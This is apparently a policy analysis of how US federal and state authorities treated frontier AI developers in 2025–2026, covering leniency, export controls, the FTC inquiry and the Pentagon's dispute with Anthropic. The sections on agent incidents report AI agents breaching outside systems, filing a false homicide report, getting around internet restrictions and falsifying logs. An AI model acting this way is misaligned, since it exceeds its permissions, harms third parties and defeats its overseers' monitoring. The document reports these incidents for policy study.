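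The Journal was probably describing the coming selection. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* takes its list of the champions' benefits from the exports programme's website, and the newspaper expected an announcement within a week. But three days after the selection, Stan still treated the list of champions as a separate, future announcement. So "national champion" is the press's name for American companies, and it's unclear whether the government will adopt it.

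The companies count as national champions under the definition used here, whether or not Washington calls them that. It describes their foreign sales as a race it has to win, and so treats their success as a national interest.

### Whether export support relaxes any rule

Selection does not relax any safety rule. Under the programme's terms, selected companies receive no antitrust immunity "or any exemption from other applicable laws," and must still comply with export controls. Applicants also had to describe the privacy and security measures in their packages and the cybersecurity standards those measures would meet.

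Priority in export licensing comes closest to regulatory relief. Waiting for a licence is a regulatory burden, and a selected company may wait less than a similar company outside the programme. The standard for granting the licence stays the same. Priority would become leniency if officials approved exports they would have refused with more time, but there is no evidence of that so far. Comparing refusal rates inside and outside the programme would be a good way to check.

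The Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules on the day it announced the 33 consortia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export rule. The government had never enforced it, so rescinding it made little difference to companies.

Nvidia's sales to China are a better example of relief from export controls. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lobbying explains that decision better than a wish to keep China behind. Lau and colleagues reported that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, not a developer of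 frontier models, but its case shows that a national champion can win relief that helps the foreign rival.

### The revoked order and the AI Action Plan

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans and safety-test results. Trump revoked it in January 2025. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" and said he had told his administration to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

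The revocation meets the first two parts of the three-part test, because the reporting duty was a written federal rule and developers no longer had to comply with it. But the rule was modest. Biden's order did not cap training or require a licence to release a model, and Commerce had not finalised its proposed permanent reporting rule when Biden left office.

The White House published its AI Action Plan, whose title begins "Winning the Race," in July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in a database of AI policies, lists three measures that could ease regulatory burdens on AI developers: removing regulations, considering a state's AI rules when awarding federal money, and reviewing the FTC's past actions. The plan also supports safety work, including model evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity measures.

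The AI Action Plan does not repeal any rules by itself. The effect of its review of FTC actions is the easiest to measure, because the review covers cases the agency had already brought under existing law. In December 2025 the FTC cited the plan when it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews. This gave Rytr real relief, but Rytr is a small company, not a major competitor to Chinese AI developers.

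### Attempts to override state AI laws

The administration and its allies in Congress have worked harder on federal pre-emption than on any other kind of relief. The table lists the main steps.

| Date | Step | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill | None |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order to challenge state laws in court and withhold some federal money | Pressure on states, but no law displaced |
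| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | None without legislation |
| 1 July 2026 | The FTC votes 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement about pre-emption | None while it remains a proposal |
| 23 July 2026 | Two House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | Would block new state duties in three areas |
| 19 November 2026 | The bill's Democratic sponsor proposes to preserve stricter state laws | Would displace only weaker laws |

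In December 2025, Trump tried to achieve by executive order some of what the Senate had refused to enact. The order set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no power to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers his objections to each later step.

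Butler's point matters for the three-part test. State laws are a clear benchmark, but an executive order cannot repeal them, so developers must still comply unless a court or Congress intervenes. The order can influence states by threatening them with lawsuits and loss of funding.

Colorado may be an example of Washington sparing AI developers from regulation. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over the state's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. The privacy group EPIC complained that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements. The federal lawsuit may have hastened the change, but state legislators made it, and businesses had opposed the original law from the start. The original law mainly covered AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, which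 have little to do with frontier research.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the failed moratorium. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and apply their general laws. A separate House draft from June 2026 would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

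In November Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, proposed making the act a minimum standard that states could exceed. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to her changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so her version now has better prospects than a broad override of state laws. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reported that the National Governors Association also asked Congress to preserve state authority, a position with support from both parties. There was still no comprehensive federal AI law at the beginning of December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

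Pre-emption does not always produce leniency. If Congress replaced a state's audit requirement with an equally strict federal one, developers would avoid the cost of complying with different state rules but face the same scrutiny. The ten-year moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them with comparable federal rules, so it would have been a clear case of leniency if it had passed.

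### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement on how companies should control their most advanced models. The signatories came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not break into other systems;
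- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

No one can directly enforce the safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed. Trump called it "morally binding," but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also doesn't appoint a government auditor or set a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could hire a lenient auditor and set a low bar for passing without breaking its promises. The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, but commitments this general would make deception hard to prove in court.

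The accord fails the first part of the three-part test because no federal rule previously required such audits. On paper, it commits the companies to more than federal law did. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord could still lead to leniency if lawmakers accepted it as a substitute for a binding law. When Trump signed it, senators of both parties were negotiating a bill that would require safeguards and give the government a role in testing. He told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing," according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. But the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and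 Industry Leaders* (2026). That makes it harder for them to argue that a law with the same four requirements would ruin them.

### The request for antitrust protection

Under the accord, the companies also agreed to meet to set safety standards. Antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on, and Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver so that developers can cooperate on safety without being accused of collusion.

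Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a limited version that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data from them. Lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defence bill by mid-September, according to a Bloomberg source cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December.

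The case for legal protection is strongest when companies share information for security. A foreign developer can spread its distillation campaign across several American companies, each of which sees only the activity on its own accounts. If the companies share their records, they can recognise the campaign sooner and block it. But those records may also reveal customers, prices or plans, which competitors are not supposed to share, so cautious lawyers may advise against sharing anything.

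Existing antitrust law already allows much cooperation on AI safety among developers. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that statement as a model and notes that companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the department's antitrust division under Biden, said that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said the company saw no need for a waiver and had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

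However, guidance from the two agencies does not stop private parties from suing, and a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect triple damages. Only Congress can remove that risk, which it could do through a narrow statute protecting the exchange of security information. It's uncertain how many useful exchanges the risk has prevented.

An agreement to slow down is much harder to fit within existing law. The 2014 statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors how the law should treat such an agreement. Slowing down together could reduce the danger, but it could also let the largest companies keep prices high and delay newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption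 a ruse. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and compared them to "moat digging," according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

*An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a paper from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that any developer using an antitrust exemption should, in return, regularly release capable open-weight models after independent evaluators have checked the risks. The aim is to give users an American alternative to Chinese models, which accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 percent for American ones. The condition would help smaller firms that build on open models. It would also let Chinese developers download the weights, although the exemption is partly meant to stop them from copying American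 models.

An antitrust exemption would meet the first two parts of the three-part test, since antitrust law is the benchmark and the developers would be treated more gently than other companies. But Congress has not passed one, so it is still only a request. It would also be unusual relief, because relaxing a competition rule could make it easier for companies to take more care over safety.

### Which measures foreign rivalry explains

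For the third part of the test, the table compares the reasons given for each measure with other plausible explanations.

| Measure | Rule relaxed so far | Rivalry in the stated reasons | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports programme | None | Explicit, including competition with China | Promotion of exports in general |
| Revocation of Biden's order | Federal reporting duty | American leadership, in general terms | Party politics and dislike of regulation |
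| AI Action Plan | None directly, though the FTC cited it in the Rytr case | A race for leadership | Dislike of regulation |
| Federal pre-emption | None directly | A race with adversaries | Cost of differing state rules |
| White House accord | None existed | None in the companies' commitments | Preference for self-regulation |
| Antitrust exemption | None yet | Explicit, in the clause on Chinese companies | Safety cooperation |

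China features most clearly in the two measures that have not relaxed a safety rule. Rivalry with China is part of the exports programme's design, but the programme provides industrial support. The Banks–Schiff bill names Chinese companies, but it concerns competition law, and most of its subjects would be dangerous even without China.

Trump's reason for revoking Biden's order is much less specific. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. In January 2025 Trump also told agencies in every field to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. An administration with that policy would probably have revoked the order even if China had no AI industry. The Rytr decision supports this reading, because the FTC gave similar relief to a company with no part in the race.

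Rivalry is a more plausible motive for federal pre-emption. In his December 2025 order, Trump describes a race with adversaries and argues that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. He was explaining his own decision, but the reason was also convenient, because the policy pleased companies that wanted fewer rules. The order's other concerns were unrelated to China. For instance, it called for officials to identify state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers.

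The industry's main argument for pre-emption does not depend on China either. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this would come from extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. The estimate relies on the group's own assumptions. State laws also generally apply to any company doing business in the state, so pre-emption would also relieve Chinese developers that sell there.

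The accord is the hardest measure to attribute. Trump's wish to win the race may explain why he chose voluntary promises over binding rules, but he also generally prefers companies to regulate themselves and doubts that AI is dangerous. Any one of these reasons would have been enough to produce a voluntary agreement.

Ferguson's reaction to the antitrust request shows that not everyone in the administration accepts the race argument. Trump made him chairman of the FTC, and the developers could cite Chinese theft of their models as a reason for protection. He still suspected them of trying to shut out their competitors, most of which are American.

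## Where American AI developers have been restrained, and by whom

In 2026 the US government promoted American AI developers but also restrained some of them. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take two models offline. The Pentagon barred the company's products from defence work, and the FTC began investigating several developers. These actions do not fit the simplest version of the leniency theory, in which the government goes easy on American companies because they are competing with China. But a government can restrain a national champion without making the public safer, for example to secure military access or control exports.

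### The agent incidents

The July attack on Hugging Face was the most serious of several incidents in which AI agents entered or contacted outside systems without permission. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports that OpenAI attributed the attack to two of its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the attack was still the worst example of unexpected behaviour the company had seen. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

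Other incidents involved government bodies. OpenAI's models interacted with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The company said the models read only public information and compromised nothing. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. In July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

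These incidents range in seriousness from reading a public web page without being asked, a minor fault, to a false homicide report, which could send armed officers to a stranger's door. Most of the known cases come from the companies' own disclosures, which include only what the companies noticed and chose to report. According to Infobae, the technology site Ars Technica found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sometimes been slow to notify the organisations concerned.

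### The companies' own pauses

The developers slowed some of their own work after the incidents. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped more of its training after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. It then delayed the launch of its newest model over safety concerns, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

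The companies presented these pauses as their own decisions, so the pauses are not evidence of strict regulation. They show that a leading developer can stop some of its work for weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which weakens the claim that any delay would be too harmful to accept. But a company can end a voluntary pause at any time, and the pause may also reduce the pressure on officials to write a rule, as the White House accord could.

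### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC is investigating whether AI companies have broken federal laws against unfair and deceptive practices. It confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, but a source quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* said it had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The attack therefore cannot be the only reason for the inquiry.

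Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, broke the news that the FTC had sent its first formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. The demands, each more than 50 pages long, covered records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. The inquiry also covers METR, an independent research group that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to analyse their incidents.

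By early November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company. But in the prospectus for its stock market listing, published on the day of the testimony demand, Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. It also expected disproportionate government scrutiny to continue.

The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and testimony, and it can sue those that mislead or unfairly harm consumers. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Instead, it obtains an order, and the company faces fines if it breaks it. The law applies more naturally to a developer that exaggerated the safety of its product than to one whose agents attacked another business during a private test.

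FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson rejects the idea that the agents acted on their own. He told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed the systems had followed instructions, and he compared them to tools. The developers described some of the same behaviour as unexpected. Both accounts can be true, because an agent can follow an instruction in a way nobody anticipated. Ferguson's view makes it harder for the companies to blame the model, so it offers little basis for leniency.

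### The Super Intelligence Force

Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The task force has 120 days to recommend how the federal government should oversee AI, so its report is due in early 2027. In his announcement, quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Trump gave it the job of ensuring "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence."

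An official who investigates the developers therefore also belongs to a body meant to keep them ahead of foreign competitors. The FAA had a similar conflict in the 1960s, when it promoted a supersonic airliner that it would later have had to certify. Clayton has publicly argued for both goals. He said "the risk of not being first is high," but told an interviewer that developers are responsible if their products hack websites. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he wants to require companies to address any harm without holding back development.

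In October the task force told AI companies to report security incidents and fix their causes, and called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. It also warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). UA.News noted that the reports did not explain how the government would monitor compliance or punish a company that stayed silent. After the visa applications came to light, Clayton said the task force had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems, which was a firm instruction but not a penalty.

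Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's website, says the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report incidents. This is a weak source for an important claim. If the claim is accurate, the policy would be an example of light penalties, one of the forms of leniency described earlier, but there could be a good safety reason for it. American aviation regulators have long offered pilots some protection from penalties when they promptly report an unintentional violation, because the regulators learn more that way. Much would depend on whether a company could use a report to escape punishment for serious negligence.

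### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed his main order on the security of advanced AI on 2 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had been due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) adds that the administration feared the draft would be a "blocker" to innovation and competitiveness. The final version cut the government's pre-release review of models from 90 days to 30. Companies had argued that a longer review would delay their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

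The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs federal agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The government and the developer can also jointly choose which partners get early access to strengthen their defences.

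All of this is voluntary for the developer. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. Officials would therefore have no power under the order to hold back a model, even if they concluded that it was dangerous.

The order's main aim is cyber defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. The tests cover only part of the danger that became visible that summer, because they measure whether a model can hack a system but not whether it would do so unasked.

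The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. But the provision is much less useful against careless developers than against criminals, because the main federal hacking statute punishes intentional access. Prosecutors would struggle to charge a company whose agents had broken in against its wishes.

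The change from 90 days to 30 is some of the best evidence that worry about competitiveness has softened a federal AI safety measure. It does not fully pass the three-part test because a rejected draft is a weak benchmark. Governments often soften drafts after hearing from the people affected, and under the final order the government still asked more of developers than it would have without one. The accounts of the decision also do not mention China. Concern about slow product releases could have shortened the review even without a foreign rival, and Sacks opposed new rules partly because he thought they would entrench the biggest companies.

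### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This imposed a licence requirement on two of the country's most advanced models ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. The disclaimer applied only to one section of the order, and the department used a different law.

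HEAL Security, a cybersecurity site, reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules against military-intelligence use by foreigners. Commerce had never before applied this part of the Act to a commercially available AI model. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had warned that users might be able to bypass the models' safeguards, a practice known as jailbreaking.

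The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, because export law can treat giving them access to controlled technology as an export. Anthropic said it could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Even the NSA lost access to Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). On 26 June the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

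The episode had some value for public safety, because stronger safeguards against jailbreaking make misuse harder for criminals anywhere, including in the United States. But the rule required licences based on nationality, so a British doctor using Mythos harmlessly would have needed one, while an American who jailbroke it to attack a hospital would not. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users.

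Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, complained that the controls had restricted only the organisations that urgently needed to test their defences. Nextgov noted that Chinese open-source models were beginning to show cyber capabilities like those of the leading American developers. If foreign attackers could already use comparable tools, controls on American models would hurt defenders more than attackers. But UK AISI and CAISI later found that one of the strongest Chinese models remained well below the frontier on cyber tasks, which suggests that Mythos was still worth keeping from hostile governments.

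The controls show how quickly Washington can act against a developer when it has a suitable legal power. Commerce acted without waiting for a serious attack or for Congress to pass an AI law. But Slaughter and May's American colleagues report concern that a few officials make such decisions according to their own views. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly handled Amazon's warning although he did not directly oversee AI testing. An official with so much discretion can treat one company more leniently than another without changing any rule.

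### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to relax restrictions on military use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic held a $200 million defence contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. It would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes," according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

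On 27 February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in defence work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

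Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. A federal court in California temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March, according to Anthropic's brief to the D.C. Circuit (Anthropic, 2026). The D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the other, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

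| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of threat the statute covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Sabotage or other manipulation by any person |
| Does it require a hostile motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

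The D.C. Circuit held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude within the meaning of the statute by training it to refuse certain tasks. The court accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that its reasons did not matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might stop Claude from performing national-security functions.

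Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that openly enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked. The National Law Review warns of the same danger for ordinary software, since a supplier that can update a program or cut off a nonpaying customer can also "manipulate" the program.

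The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. The California court found that officials were unconstitutionally retaliating against Anthropic for speaking out on AI policy, as summarised in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The D.C. Circuit found no such link, noting that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of its public advocacy for AI safety and had broken off the relationship only over the contract.

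On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case. For now the ban applies to defence work but not to the whole federal government.

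The designation was about military access. A defender of the Pentagon could say that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools, and that software that refuses an order during a military operation could lead to deaths. Even on that view, the Pentagon penalised a company for keeping a limit on its product and was not trying to make Claude safer for the public. Other developers may now hesitate to add limits of their own.

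### What the federal restrictions have in common

The strictest federal actions had the weakest connection to public safety.

| Federal action | Main aim | What developers had to do |
|---|---|---|
| FTC inquiry | Consumer protection | Produce documents and testimony |
| Task force's reporting instruction | Security and public safety | Report and fix incidents, with no stated penalty |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber defence | Nothing, because the review is voluntary |
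| Controls on Mythos and Fable | Keeping the models from foreign users | Get a licence or cut off foreign users |
| Pentagon designation | Military access | Lose defence business |

The government gave Anthropic orders with immediate commercial consequences when it wanted to control who could use Claude and for what purpose, but it responded to the agent incidents with instructions and demands for information. This does not prove that Washington was lenient about the incidents, because a fair investigation takes time and the FTC might still bring a serious case. Officials who wanted to be strict about safety also had fewer tools, since Washington already had strong laws on exports and military purchasing but Congress had given no agency the job of approving AI models.

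Both of the strictest actions were taken against Anthropic, which had publicly disagreed with the administration about AI policy. They may therefore reflect that company's relations with the government more than Washington's general treatment of AI developers. Yet in November, while the Pentagon's designation was still in force, the Trump administration was planning to name Anthropic one of its AI "national champions," according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026). A government can want a company's products to beat Chinese ones abroad and still punish the company at home for refusing a demand.

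Rivalry with China could encourage that kind of strictness. If officials think the most capable models will decide a military contest, they have more reason to keep those models from foreigners and to insist on using them without restrictions. The same belief would then lead them to excuse developers from safety rules while tightening control over exports and military use. The D.C. Circuit case does not establish that Hegseth reasoned this way, since the contract dispute is enough to explain what he did.

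### State laws

State governments have less reason than Washington to treat AI developers as national champions, although California gains from having many of them. Slaughter and May count more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 state legislatures by July 2026. Most state AI laws concern particular uses, such as chatbots or hiring. California and New York have also written laws for developers of frontier models.

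California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The Act also protects employees who report serious dangers.

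The California law might not have applied to most of the incidents described above. It counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident if someone dies or is injured, and none of the agents is known to have hurt anyone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless the developer was testing for that behaviour. Whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies would therefore depend on whom the agents were deceiving when they falsified logs and what the exercise was meant to test.

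New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are tiny for a company like Anthropic, which investors reportedly valued at more than $900 billion by September. The reporting duties may matter more than the fines, because other authorities and private plaintiffs can use what a company discloses.

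States can also use their general consumer laws, which have already cost Meta far more than these penalties would. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors, according to Infobae. If a court agrees with them, it could order OpenAI to change the product. The case shows that a developer's importance to the race with China does not protect it from state officials, though it has little to do with agents that escape during tests. Congress could weaken the states' independence by overriding their AI laws, as the White House has asked.

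### The European Union and the power to ground a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or order the developer to withdraw or recall it, which is the closest equivalent in AI regulation to grounding an aircraft. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

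The European Commission can remove an American model from the European market without Washington's agreement, just as foreign aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX in 2019 without the FAA's. Losing European customers would be expensive for a developer. Because the Commission answers to other governments, it finds American arguments about the AI race less persuasive. But Europe has its own AI developers, so an order against an American model would raise suspicions of protectionism. Such suspicions were easier to dismiss with the MAX because several of the countries that grounded it had no aircraft industry to protect.

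A ban on an AI model would also be harder to justify quickly. Two crashes in five months gave aviation authorities a visible reason to act, while AI regulators depend heavily on developers' reports of their own tests. European businesses that have built their work around an American model may oppose its withdrawal. Those businesses learned from the June export controls how suddenly they could lose a model, and Slaughter and May advises companies that rely on a single American supplier to make contingency plans.

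The biggest difference between grounding an airliner and keeping an AI model off the market is where the danger arises. Grounding an airliner protects passengers because they can't board it. The EU's rules apply mainly once a company offers a model on the European market, and generally exempt earlier research and testing. Several of the 2026 incidents happened during tests in the United States. An agent that escapes from such a test can attack a computer in Paris even if the model was never available to European customers.
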